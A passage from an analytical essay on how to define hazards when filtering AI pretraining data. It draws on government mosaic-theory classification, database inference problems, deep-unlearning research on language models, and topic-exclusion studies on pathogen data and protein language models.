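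Removing one page can be sensible even if that page is no more to blame than the others, just as a plumber can stop a leak by closing whichever valve is easiest to reach, without asking which valve was at fault. The argument from blame shows that "hazardous" is sometimes not a property of a document, but it does not settle whether removing documents is a good remedy.

The clause also protects the donor only while nobody else makes the match. That protection is weak for two short notices in the same town, but may be substantial for 168 sets of ratings that the Army hands out one at a time.

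### A claim that is hard to disprove

Jameel Jaffer, then a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, calls it uncontroversial in *The Mosaic Theory* (Jaffer, 2010) that insignificant information may become significant when combined with other information. He thinks the controversy starts when the government uses the theory to justify actions such as withholding records, silencing people who would otherwise have a right to speak, or collecting information that people would otherwise keep confidential.

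David Pozen criticised the use of the mosaic theory in records disputes in a 2005 Yale Law Journal article, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*. He too thought the theory essentially valid, but he argued that agencies had applied it more aggressively since the attacks of September 2001, in ways that nobody could falsify and that invited abuse and overbreadth.

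The difficulty is easy to see once the claim is written out. An official who withholds item d asserts that:

there is some set S of other items for which H(S) ≤ t but H(S with d added) > t

To refute this claim, a requester would have to rule out every possible S, including sets of secrets the requester has never seen. The official doesn't have to name S. The claim can cover almost any scrap of information, since almost any scrap completes some imaginable set.

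In Defense Media Network's interview *Government Secrecy and “Mosaic Theory”*, Charles Davis, a journalism professor at the University of Missouri, called mosaic theory "a doctrine without limits" under which the government need only "tell a good story". He found it plausible for defence and intelligence, and sometimes perfectly justified, but he was alarmed by its spread to agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency, which have no spies to guard against. The Federation of American Scientists warned that classification by compilation lends itself to misuse because it is more subjective than ordinary classification.

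The government replies, with an argument the judges adopted in Marchetti, that an official who knows the other pieces can see why one matters better than a judge with a single file. Explaining the danger in open court might also reveal the rest of the mosaic. This is a fair point, but it means outsiders can't check the claim. The two sides then disagree about who should get the benefit of the doubt. The executive order says not to classify information when there is significant doubt about the need, but this provision creates no rights that a court can enforce. Someone who requests a declassification review can appeal to a panel of senior officials, but ISOO counted more than 1,200 appeals waiting there in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed its deadlines.

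Pozen argued, contrary to precedent, that judges should scrutinize mosaic claims more closely, though he did not ask them to abandon the theory. A demanding judge could require the agency to describe S and r in private and explain who is likely to hold the missing pieces. The agency's claim would then be about a particular set rather than some imaginable one, so it could be wrong.

### Twenty-three silos, or 499

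Even when everyone agrees that a collection is dangerous and its individual members are not, someone has to decide how large the collection must be to count as dangerous. Quist cites a puzzle that E. Smith published in the classification managers' journal in 1982. If the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are classified, how should 23 locations be classified, or 498, or 499?

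Real guidance has had the same gap. Some guides on communications security left individual inventory reports unclassified but classified any "substantially complete" list of certain materials at a facility. Quist asks whether that means 75%, 85%, 95% or 99%. He adds that choosing the percentage is a new classification decision, which the staff who apply such guides have no authority to make. The Defense Department's manual has since barred these staff from relying on memory or on "general rules" about broad classes of information.

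Part of this problem is only the ordinary vagueness of words like "heap", which officials can settle by setting a threshold. A limit of 50 locations would be arbitrary but usable, like a speed limit.

The right number of locations depends on how the harm arises, so it can't be set arbitrarily. If each location does a little harm of its own, the damage rises steadily from the first silo, and even a single location isn't quite harmless. If the harm comes from an attacker being certain that no silo is missing, the damage stays low until the list is complete, and 499 locations may be tolerable. If the secret is a pattern, such as regular spacing, a few dozen locations could give away the rest, and 23 may already be too many.

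Officials can't determine how many items are too many until they say what they are protecting. The executive order's clause requires them to identify the extra relationship, which is more than "substantially complete" required. On this point the clause is better than its critics say, provided officials apply it as written.

A numerical limit also works only if someone keeps count, and the district judge in Taylor doubted that the Army could. Two people with 250 locations each may never meet, or they may be colleagues who could combine what they have.

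### From government files to training text

A government can withhold information it holds. The executive order keeps its predecessor's rule that the government must own, produce or control information to classify it, and the Defense Department's manual further limits the classification of private research. If a contractor worked without access to related secrets, the department may not classify the results unless the government acquires a proprietary interest in them or the contractor asks. A developer, by contrast, can't withhold most of its pretraining corpus, because almost all of it is other people's published writing. It can only choose which of that writing to train its model on.

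When the developer leaves out the page about the baker's flour, that page and the other eight stay on the web. Nobody loses the right to read or publish anything, which removes most of Jaffer's objection. But leaving the page out gives little protection, because a user who finds it online can paste it into the prompt. In the American Friends case, the appeals court sent back the question of how much of the material was already in the public library. For nearly every web corpus, the material is already public, so the only protection left is the labour of assembling the pieces.

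Pretraining also loses the strongest advantage of the compilation clause, which is that officials can lock up one binder and leave the papers it was copied from in circulation, so nobody has to give up the innocent uses. Pretraining has no separate binder, because a model that has learned from the nine pages combines them itself. The closest equivalent would be to train on everything and restrict who may use the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can do this, but not once the weights are public. Under the Defense Department's manual, officials may reclassify released information only if they can reasonably recover it, which means that most holders are known and every copy can be retrieved, and downloaded weights would fail that test within a day.

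The clause's requirement to name the extra relationship is worth keeping, and developers are better placed than judges to enforce it. For a claim about a corpus, the set S must be in the corpus, or at most in the corpus and the user's prompt. A developer can ask a researcher who objects to a page as part of a mosaic to identify the other parts, and no secrecy rule need stop colleagues from looking at them. The developer could also keep the count that the Army claimed to keep.

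Without that requirement, Davis's worry applies with more force to a filter than to an agency. A filter that removes anything that "could contribute to something dangerous" would remove most of a chemistry syllabus and many complaints about electricity bills. Someone whose request an agency refuses can go to court, but nobody sues over a page missing from a training set, so the only check is the developer's own interest in a useful model. Because the developer can't restrict the combination while leaving its parts alone, it can't decide what to delete just by judging the collection hazardous. It also has to work out which facts the dangerous conclusion depends on and which pages supply them.

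## Defining the hazard as a combination of facts

A hazard criterion can name a conclusion instead of a kind of document. The hazard is then any set of facts from which a reader could infer that conclusion, wherever in the corpus the facts appear, and a filter succeeds when no complete set remains. To protect the swimming-pool donor, the developer removes facts until her name can no longer be inferred from the rest, without having to decide whether the newspaper or the trade gazette exposed her. Database researchers worked on this problem in the 1980s, and machine-learning researchers have recently given it exact definitions while trying to make trained models forget things.

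### The inference problem in databases

A multilevel database stores records of differing secrecy and shows each user only the records their clearance permits. The 1996 survey by Ashby and colleagues describes two ways secrets can get out even if the access controls work perfectly. In the inference problem, users deduce secret information from the less secret data they can see. In the aggregation problem, an organisation judges that a collection deserves a higher classification than any item in it. The standard example, which the survey takes from Lunt's *Aggregation and Inference* (1989), is an intelligence agency's telephone book, in which each entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified.

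Ashby and colleagues ask what the agency wants to hide, which could be the total number of staff, the size of one department or the identity of a few special employees. As with the missile silos, the limit on entries depends on the answer. They regard many rules about collections as an indirect way to prevent an inference that nobody has stated. Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994), in *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, argued that it should be possible to state the specific secrets in a database that need protection.

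In 1984 the computer scientists Goguen and Meseguer called a set of data "inferentially closed" if it already contains everything that a reader could infer from its members. A database has an inference problem if the data available to some class of user is not closed, because those users can then infer something they were not supposed to have. Goguen and Meseguer did not specify which inferences count. They noted that, for most systems of inference worth considering, a program can confirm that a fact follows but may run forever if it doesn't.

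Another researcher, Lin, studied collections that overlap, where the owner can protect fewer items by choosing ones that several sensitive combinations share. In an example from the survey, the sensitive combinations are ABC, ACF, DFYZ and EFGH. F appears in all of them except ABC, so protecting F and any one of A, B or C breaks every combination and leaves the other eight items open. The survey doesn't list the pair B and F.

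Finding the best choice is hard in general. Su proved that one version of the labelling problem, in which the owner tries to keep as much data as possible available, is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Engineers still built tools for the problem, such as DISSECT, from the research institute SRI. It searched a database's design for routes by which a user could reach a secret relationship, and raised labels to block them according to costs that its operator set. *Elimination of inference channels by optimal upgrading* (Stickel, 1994) presents part of this work.

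Such tools could not account for what users already knew. Many researchers adopted a "closed-world assumption", under which users draw inferences only from the database, but real users also have common sense and knowledge of the field. Ashby and colleagues concluded that no general solution is possible, because no system can account for outside knowledge and human reasoning.

### What follows from a set of facts

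*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to language models. The paper is about removing facts from a trained model, but its definitions do not depend on how the model learned those facts.

They write a fact as a triple of an object, a relation and another object, such as (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross), which means that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. A knowledge base K is a set of such facts. A rule states that certain facts together imply another, for example:

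(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

If X's husband is Z, and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. The deductive closure of K under a set of rules R, written Ω(K, R), is the smallest set that contains K and to which the rules can add nothing new. If U is the set of facts that a method removes, then the method has deeply unlearned a target fact k when:

k is not in Ω(K without U, R)

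Wu and colleagues call it superficial unlearning when a method removes k but leaves other facts that imply it.

Their example has three facts: Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, her husband is Xavier Ross, and Wyatt's father is Xavier. The first is the target. If a method removes only that fact, anyone who can get the other two out of the model can still derive it from the rule above, with Camila as X, Wyatt as Y and Xavier as Z.

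If the method removes the target and the father fact, the model still retains the fact of whom Camila married, but nothing connects Wyatt to either of them, so the target no longer follows. Removing the target and the husband fact also works, because the model retains who Wyatt's father is but not that he is Camila's husband.

Each of these two pairs is a minimal deep unlearning set, meaning that removing both facts is enough and removing only one is not. Removing all three facts would also work, but one of the removals would be unnecessary.

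A minimal set isn't necessarily the smallest one that works. Suppose K also contains the fact that Xavier's wife is Camila, and a rule turns any wife fact into the matching husband fact. Removing the target and the father fact still works. Removing the target and the husband fact no longer works, because the rule can derive the husband fact again from the wife fact. The wife fact would have to be removed too, which makes a minimal set of three. A minimum cut is the set with the lowest total weight among those that work, so if every fact has the same weight, it is the pair with the father fact.

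Two measures follow from these definitions. Recall is the share of a minimal set that a method has removed, counted against whichever minimal set it comes closest to completing:

recall = the largest value of |U ∩ U*| / |U*|, over all minimal sets U*

Accuracy is the share of the facts outside that minimal set that the model still has. Recall here is different from a document filter's recall. For example, the full set of facts might be the three original facts, without the wife fact, plus two unrelated ones, that Sloane Lee was born in 1908 and that she is a banker. A method that removes only the target gets a recall of 1/2 and an accuracy of 1. A method that removes all three family facts gets a recall of 1 but an accuracy of 2/3, because it removes one of the three facts it should have kept.

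Any method with a recall below 1, even 0.9, has failed, because the target can still be deduced from the remaining facts. If the target no longer followed, the removed facts would include a complete minimal set, and recall would be exactly 1.

### Picking one fact from each combination

Wu and colleagues find minimal sets by working backwards from the target. Their procedure lists every combination of facts that implies the target under some rule, then removes one fact at random from each combination that hasn't already lost one. It then treats each removed fact as a new target, because the remaining facts might still imply it, and repeats until there is nothing more to block.

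The repetition matters in cases like the plum cake. A developer might remove the oven temperature and think the recipe is safe, but one page mentions that the cake bakes alongside the scones and another gives the temperature for scones. Those two facts imply the missing temperature, so the developer must remove one of them too.

The procedure may remove more than it needs to, so a second stage prunes the removal list. It puts each removed fact back in turn and checks whether the target follows. If it doesn't, the fact stays in the knowledge base. The facts left on the list at the end form a minimal set. Because the picks are random, different runs give different sets. Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts in their test data.

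They note that calculating recall exactly can be NP-hard, which means at least as hard as NP-complete problems like Su's. The difficulty comes from the number of possible choices. If ten separate combinations of three facts each imply the target, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways to pick one fact from each, and with twenty combinations there are about 3.5 billion. When the combinations have no facts in common, a developer who wants to lose as little useful information as possible can remove the least useful fact from each. When they overlap, a more useful fact may be worth removing because it breaks several combinations at once, so the choices have to be compared together.

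This matters less to a developer in practice than it sounds, because an approximate answer still breaks every known combination, though it removes more of the retain domain than the best answer would.

### A test on invented families

To test unlearning methods, Wu and colleagues needed a model whose facts and rules they knew completely. Real knowledge bases were too incomplete, and some recorded that one country borders another but not the reverse. So they invented 100 people across four generations, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs) and 48 rules about families. They trained GPT2-XL, Phi-1.5, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b on these facts until the models had memorised them.

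They then applied four unlearning methods to 55 target facts, one at a time. Gradient ascent, the simplest, runs training in reverse on the target to make the model less likely to produce it. It could remove the target alone with little other damage, but no method reached a recall of 0.8 while keeping an accuracy of 0.8. The best result was gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, which had an average accuracy of 0.77 once recall reached 0.8, a loss of roughly 160 of the 700 facts to remove one. The losses fell mostly on the target's neighbours. At that level of recall, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts on the two Llama models, but only about 60% of the family relationships.

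The 0.8 threshold is also lenient, since the target can still be deduced at that recall. Wu and colleagues say that removing one fact from their data can require removing more than ten facts, so a method could pass the threshold with two of those facts still in place.

The result is now mostly of historical interest because the models were small even then and unlearning methods have since changed. The larger models did somewhat better, which Wu and colleagues attributed to a better grasp of how facts are related, though they did not test that explanation.

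### Cutting the paths a model already knows

Wu and colleagues had a complete list of rules because they had written it. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026) presents DUMIC, a method that does not use such a list. It works by asking the model how it might reconstruct a target.

The software starts by searching for chains of facts that link the two ends of a target. For "Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings", from the Harry Potter novels, it prompts the model for facts about Ron, then for facts about each person or thing mentioned, looking for chains that end at Ginny, such as one through their father, Arthur. A model's answers leave out some of what it has learned, so the software also uses a technique called the Jacobian lens to read candidate names from the model's internal activity while it answers. The software keeps a candidate only if the model then confirms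 a relation.

Next, a language model judges whether the facts in each chain support the target, and the software discards the chains whose facts don't. The software also tests how confident the model is in each fact, using multiple-choice questions with an "unknown" option.

Finally, the software breaks the chains with a minimum cut. It removes the set of facts that breaks every chain with the lowest total confidence, on the assumption that facts the model holds more confidently are more valuable to keep. Suppose the target is that Ada is Dan's grandmother. The model is 0.9 confident that Ada is Ben's mother, 0.5 that Ben is Dan's father, 0.8 that Ben is married to Cara, and 0.6 that Cara is Dan's mother. Both routes from Ada to Dan go through Ben. Removing "Ada is Ben's mother" breaks both routes with a total of 0.9, while removing the two facts about Dan's parents gives a total of 1.1,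 so the software removes the first. If the model were only 0.2 and 0.4 confident about Dan's parents, the software would remove those two facts instead.

For chains like these, a computer can find the minimum cut quickly, even in a large network of facts. The method avoids the NP-hard problem by assuming that every inference is a chain leading from one end of the target fact to the other.

Wang and colleagues tested it on two recent open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base, with 100 target facts from Harry Potter. They compared it with removing only the targets and with removing every supporting fact that the search had found. Their main score runs from 0, for no forgetting, to 1. A chain counts as fully broken if the model gets any fact in it wrong, and otherwise counts by how far the model's confidence in its weakest fact has dropped. Gradient ascent gave these results:

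| Model | Facts removed | Breaking of chains | Nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | none | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| | targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| | targets and all supporting facts | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
| | targets and minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |
| Gemma4-31B-Base | none | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.814 |
| | targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
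| | targets and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | targets and minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |

The perfect score on Gemma is an artefact, because a model that answers every nearby question differently and fails every reasoning problem also counts as having forgotten the supporting facts. The minimum cut avoided that collapse, and it broke chains more thoroughly than removing the targets alone on both models and with all five unlearning methods that Wang and colleagues tried. On Qwen, however, it always disturbed more nearby facts than removing the targets alone, and with gradient ascent it preserved only slightly more of them than wholesale removal.

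The cut can only break chains that the search has found. After filtering, at least one chain remained for 96% of the targets on Qwen and 93% on Gemma. But 1,376 chains remained on Gemma, compared with 2,794 from a search of a reference network built from the books themselves. The average score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the search covered the added targets less well. A hazard criterion for a whole dangerous subject could easily include more than 200 conclusions.

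### Inferences that are not chains

A reader can also reach a conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. Suppose the newspaper reports that the swimming-pool donor had just sold one of three shops, and other pages show that the sellers of two of them had nothing to give. The donor must then be the baker, who sold the third. DUMIC might well find a chain linking the donor to the three shops and one of the shops to the baker, but it would probably discard that chain as unsupported because the evidence against the other two sellers isn't in it.

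In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (August 2026), Qian, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark to see how much this variety matters. Its questions reach a forgotten fact by six forms of reasoning, including chains, elimination, arguing back from a false consequence, and applying a general rule to a case. They tested six unlearning methods on three models and measured how far each method reduced the model's accuracy on each kind of question.

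How much the model forgot depended heavily on the kind of reasoning a question required. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 72% on direct questions but by only 33% on questions that required elimination. Another method lowered it by 63.5% on questions that required chained reasoning and by 27.6% on questions that reason back from a false consequence. No form of reasoning was always the hardest to block. Some newer methods worked well on elimination questions but left the model more accurate than before on questions that apply a rule to a case. Tests that use only chained reasoning can therefore make a method look better than it is.

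Qian and colleagues also tried to recover unlearned facts without giving the model new information, either by changing how they questioned it or by altering the model itself. They often recovered more from multi-step questions than from direct ones. This is a warning about unlearning more than about filtering, because an unlearned model may still hold a fact it no longer states, while a model that was never trained on the fact has nothing to recover and would need to infer it. The questions are also imperfect, since language models wrote and checked them.

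Hazards that depend on quantity fit the scheme of facts and rules less well. Suppose a rival needs any 12 of the café's 24 delivery notes to estimate its turnover. Listing the combinations would take about 2.7 million rules, one for each set of 12 notes. The owner can still prevent the estimate simply by withholding 13 notes, which leaves only 11. A rule based on the number of notes suits this kind of hazard better than a list of combinations.

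### From facts in a model to documents in a corpus

These methods remove facts from a trained model, whereas a filter removes documents from a corpus. To ensure that the model doesn't learn that Wyatt's father is Xavier, a developer has to find every document that states this, in any wording or language. If a thousand pages state the fact and the filter catches 98% of them, twenty remain, which may or may not be enough for the model to learn it. Filtering documents therefore seldom removes a fact as cleanly as the definition assumes.

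Wang and colleagues count a fact as gone once the model's confidence in it falls below a threshold, and they set the model's confidence in a chain to its confidence in the fact it is least sure of. A developer could apply this standard by removing enough documents that a model trained on the rest would be unsure of at least one fact in every chain. But checking this requires training a model.

The cost of removing a fact also changes. In a corpus it depends on what else the documents teach. If D(f) is the set of documents that state fact f, then for a set of facts C:

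cost(C) = the value of all documents in D(f), for any f in C, each counted once

A thousand near-identical birth notices may make a model very sure of a fact, yet removing them may lose little of value. Removing a good textbook that is the only source of another fact may lose much more. Wang and colleagues weight each fact by the model's confidence in it, which would get both cases wrong. Removing facts that share documents also loses less when they are removed together than separately, so the standard method for finding a minimum cut, which adds up a fixed weight for each fact, must be changed to give the right answer.

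Removing a sentence rather than a whole page would discard less training data. Rathi and Radford's token-level filtering could do this, and the missing context would matter less here because the labeller only needs to recognise a statement of a fact that the developer has already chosen to cut.

Nobody has a list of all the facts in a web corpus, but the developer needs only the ones near the named conclusions. The developer could look for them by searching a model trained earlier on similar text. The search by Wang and colleagues took about 80 seconds for each target, so a thousand targets would take less than a day. Removing the facts it finds would still miss any route to a conclusion that only a more capable successor could find. The search results would also be sensitive, because they would show which facts are key to reaching the named conclusions.

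### When nobody can list the rules

The definition of deep unlearning depends on a particular set of rules, so a target that can't be deduced with 48 rules may be deducible with 49. This hardly matters for invented families, because the people who wrote the data also wrote the rules. But the rule about Camila's child would fail for a real stepmother, because Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage.

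Scientists reason by analogy, estimate from rough regularities, generalise from a few cases and fill gaps with assumptions, so there is no fixed list of facts that completes a scientific inference. SRI's researchers distinguished three kinds of conclusion: those that follow by strict proof, those that follow only if the reader supplies a missing assumption, and those that merely become unacceptably likely. Most scientific inferences belong to the last two kinds, but Wu and colleagues' definitions cover only strict proof. Wu and colleagues say that a richer account of facts and deduction is still needed, and they leave open the case in which a developer doesn't know all the facts or rules.

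Deductive closure can also include too much, because it ignores the effort needed to derive a conclusion. Denning and Morgenstern raised this objection to a related measure in the 1980s, using the example of an encrypted message. The original text follows from the encrypted version because anyone could, in principle, try every key, but nobody can do this in practice. If a developer treated everything that follows from a chemistry textbook as already present in it, almost any technical conclusion might count as present, and few textbooks would count as safe.

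A developer could limit the number of steps, as Wang and colleagues do with a maximum chain length. The hazard of a set of facts would then be the chance that a reader of stated ability reaches the conclusion within that limit. This estimate lacks the certainty of a proof and depends on a judgement about the reader. Whether models draw such conclusions without help is a separate empirical question.

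The procedure carries over best. The developer has to name the conclusion to be prevented, list the known combinations of facts that lead to it, and then choose which facts to remove based on how much their loss would matter. This determines which piece to withhold, something the keystone principle does not specify.

The most economical cut is a poor choice for a filter, however. By definition, putting any one fact back into a minimal set undoes it. If the developer removes only the soaking time from the nine-step cake recipe, a user who finds that one page and pastes it into the prompt has the whole recipe again. A developer could build in a margin. If users might supply up to m missing facts themselves, then, leaving aside the target fact itself:

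|U ∩ S| ≥ m + 1, for every combination S that implies k

If a user can supply three missing steps, the developer has to remove four. Each additional step removed takes out more ordinary baking knowledge and does nothing about combinations missing from the list. A developer who also worries about those has reason to remove facts that are in no known combination, simply because they are close to facts that are. The developer is then mostly deciding how far the subject extends.

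## Defining the hazard as a whole topic or a share of the corpus

A list of dangerous combinations may miss some, so a developer can instead remove a whole subject from the pretraining data. If most of the combinations that lead to a capability draw on that subject, removing it breaks all of those, including the ones nobody thought of.

Suppose a developer removes every page about baking to protect the plum cake recipe. This removes the flour merchant's page and the apprentice's interview. The complaint about the electricity bill stays because it isn't about baking, but without the other steps it gives only an oven temperature. The developer can do this without knowing that the recipe has nine steps or which pages contain them.

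The swimming-pool donor is harder to protect by removing a topic. A developer could break the link to her name by removing all news of business sales, but would have no reason to choose that topic without already knowing that such news could be combined with other documents to identify her. Removing a topic therefore works better for a technical capability whose parts are closely related than for a secret that depends on a link between unrelated subjects.

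Removing a region also leaves a margin of safety when users supply some of the removed facts themselves, as long as the dangerous combination has enough of its facts inside the region. A milder version keeps part of the subject but limits how many of a capability's components appear in the corpus.

### Drawing a boundary around a topic

A topic cluster is a group of documents on similar subjects. To find clusters, developers can use software that converts each document into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar subjects, and then groups the documents whose lists are close together. People then judge the groups. If the software sorted the 410 million documents that O'Brien and colleagues used into 100,000 groups, one person spending a minute on each would need about 1,700 hours, less than a working year. However, each group would hold about 4,100 documents, so the person could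 look at only a tiny sample of them.

The alternative is an existing taxonomy, such as a library's subject headings or biologists' classification of viruses, which gives a boundary that outsiders can check. But most web pages aren't labeled with its categories, and the people who built it weren't thinking about hazard.

The developer then decides how far past the boundary to go. If T is the excluded topic and distance(d, T) is the distance from a document to the nearest member of T, the rule is:

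remove d if distance(d, T) ≤ δ

With δ at 0, the filter removes only the topic itself. A larger δ also removes near neighbours. Nobody claims these are hazardous, but the model might learn from them part of what it would have learned from the topic. Each increase in δ removes more of the retain domain, and the rule gives no criterion for where to stop.

A topic filter still labels documents one at a time, but it labels them by subject. A document's subject is usually easier to judge than its danger, and it doesn't depend on what else is in the corpus. The stricter version of O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline, which discarded every document with at least two of their technical terms, was already close to a topic filter.

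### Capping what the corpus supplies

Corpus coverage is the share of a capability's components that the corpus as a whole supplies. For a capability with n components:

coverage(C) = (number of components that C supplies) / n

To use coverage as a hazard criterion, a developer would list the components, test whether the corpus supplies each one, and remove documents until coverage is at or below a limit.

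The test has to account for how often each step appears in the corpus. The developer could count the documents that state each step, or train a small model on the corpus and prompt it for each step.

If users could supply three of the nine cake steps themselves, the corpus should supply at most five. This limit rules out all 130 possible sets of six or more steps, so nobody has to list them. But it wrongly treats the steps as interchangeable. Leaving out the instruction to preheat the oven protects nothing, because any cook would guess it. The developer could weight each step by how hard it is to guess or find, but that would require the kind of judgement that troubled officials who had to say when a list was "substantially complete".

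A cap preserves more useful text than a topic exclusion does. The developer can drop the four steps that appear on the least useful pages and keep nearly everything else about baking. But the remaining text may be enough to fill the gaps, because a model that has read thousands of cake recipes can make a good guess at an oven temperature, which it couldn't do if it had read none. The cap also requires a complete list of components, though not of the ways they combine, and a second route to the same cake would need its own list.

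Several developers have excluded topics from the training data of released models. A coverage rule seems to be only an idea so far. None of the filtering work by Chen, O'Brien, Rathi, Radford and their colleagues includes one, and neither do the biological proposals and models described next.

### Five tiers for pathogen data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed recent proposal for drawing topic boundaries. It sorts data for biological models, which learn from genetic sequences and laboratory measurements instead of prose, into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest, BDL-0, covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. BDL-1 covers data from which a model could learn general patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants). The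 higher levels narrow towards viruses that threaten people and measurements of what those viruses do. BDL-4 covers data on variants more dangerous than the natural forms.

The restrictions would tighten as the level rises. Users of BDL-1 data would need managed access, and their activity would be logged. At BDL-3 and above, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where they run their own code and can take out only results that have been checked. The rules would cover only newly created data.

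Each level combines a topic with a type of data. The scheme rests on Bloomfield and colleagues' stated assumption that data gives a model capabilities closely related to what the data contains. They also assume that measurements of function are especially important, since a sequence alone reveals little about how a virus behaves. The levels would need revising if models could generalise well enough from large volumes of sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues mention that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone.

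The boundaries aren't yet sharp enough to apply. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US research rules that require scientists to judge what they can "reasonably anticipate", but their own levels cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain properties. They propose an independent Pathogen Data Board to turn the levels into objective rules, specifying the viral families, data types and data quantities for each. The mention of quantities is the closest their proposal comes to a limit on coverage.

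Two of the proposed security tools address the combining of data, but only by individual users. Providers could limit how much data one user obtains in a given period, and software could flag unusual combinations of datasets. The Army claimed it could do this kind of counting, but users could defeat it by pooling their data.

### Virus proteins removed from a model's training

Developers of biological models have already excluded topics from training data. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, and ESM3-open, a model of proteins, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Both models perform poorly on tasks involving the excluded viruses. Evo 2 has no otherwise identical version trained with the excluded genomes, so it is unknown how much of its poor performance comes from the exclusion.

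Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained the twin models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by filling in hidden letters. The team used an existing design, ESM-2, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (individual weights), and a dataset of about 50 million protein sequences.

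They defined nested exclusion tiers, numbered so that a lower number removes more:

| Tier | What it removes | Sequences removed | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | viral families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| 2 | viral families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| 1 | all viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| 0 | all viruses and their close homologues | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The team used two even narrower tiers, for officially listed pathogens and for influenza A, only to sort the test results. The boundaries came from a public taxonomy and a database of which viruses infect which hosts. The team still had to make corrections by hand, such as adding three viruses that cause human disease but had no human host on record.

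Tier 0 is a margin around the viral proteins made up of their homologues, which are proteins with similar sequences, usually because they share an ancestor. The software compared every viral protein with the whole corpus and marked as a homologue any sequence that matched at least 30% of its amino acids over at least 80% of the length. The extra 1.9 million sequences came from organisms other than viruses.

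At every size, the team trained one model on the full corpus and others on filtered versions, all for the same number of training steps. At 3 billion parameters, they used only the tier 0 and tier 1 exclusions. They then ran three tests on proteins the models had not seen. The first measured how well a model filled in hidden letters. The second compared its predictions of how mutations affect a protein with laboratory results, using rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the mutations in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The third measured how well the model's internal activity predicted which parts of a folded protein touch.

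For viral proteins, the results were:

| Parameters | Added error from removing all viruses (tier 1) | Further error from removing homologues too (tier 0) | Change in mutation rank correlation (tier 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.0121 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.0362 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.0855 | −0.124 |

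The error is the cross-entropy on hidden letters, measured in nats. An increase of 0.173 means the probability the model gave to the right letter fell by about 16% on average. The changes in mutation prediction were statistically significant only at the two largest sizes.

The filter hardly affected performance on other proteins, changing the error on non-viral letters by at most 0.008 at any model size. From the smallest model to the largest, rank correlation on non-viral mutations rose by 0.231 with the filter and 0.232 without it. On viral mutations, it rose by 0.071 with the filter and 0.196 without it. The filter appeared to matter more at larger sizes because the unfiltered models improved much faster on viruses as they grew. Rathi and Radford had seen the same trend in text models.

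The losses varied widely between groups of viruses. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the average drop across 31 laboratory datasets on viral proteins was 0.124. The six retrovirus datasets dropped by 0.342 on average and accounted for about half of the total drop, while nine datasets on the influenza family dropped by only 0.018 on average. For the 650-million-parameter model, error in predicting hidden letters rose by 0.361 for most proteins from human-infecting viruses, but by only 0.070 for the officially listed pathogens and 0.008 for influenza A.

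The retroviruses were also the family on which the unfiltered models did best, and the filter generally did most damage in families where the unfiltered model had learned most. This unevenness is a problem for any criterion defined by topic, because average performance on "viral proteins" fell clearly, yet the pathogens on official lists, which a regulator would worry about most, lost far less than the rest of the human-infecting group.

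Maiwald and colleagues trained each model once, using a single design, for less than a third of the usual number of steps. The gap was still widening when they stopped, so longer training would probably have increased it. Their tests also measure skill with viral proteins, and nobody has worked out how that skill translates into an ability to do harm.

### What the homologues added

The homologue margin raised the number of removed sequences more than fivefold. It made almost no difference to the two smallest models, but at 3 billion parameters it added 0.0855 to the error, about one and a half times as much as removing the viruses alone did. At 650 million parameters, it roughly doubled the drop in performance at predicting which parts of a folded viral protein touch, from 1.7 to 3.6 percentage points.

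Small models learned little about viruses from the neighbouring proteins, while larger ones learned a substantial amount. A developer who tested the margin only on a small model would have concluded it was useless. This is consistent with the idea that a corpus can be safe for one model and unsafe for a more capable one.

The results also suggest that models can learn a lot about a family from its neighbours. At 650 million parameters, neither the tier 3 model nor the tier 0 model had seen any protein from families that infect humans, yet the tier 0 model did worse on most such proteins, by 0.098. That loss could only have come from removing other viruses and non-viral homologues, none of which belonged to a human-infecting family. However, removing the human-infecting families did little harm to performance on the viral families that stayed in the corpus. A model probably relies mainly on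 a family's own sequences when it has them, and on the neighbours when it doesn't.

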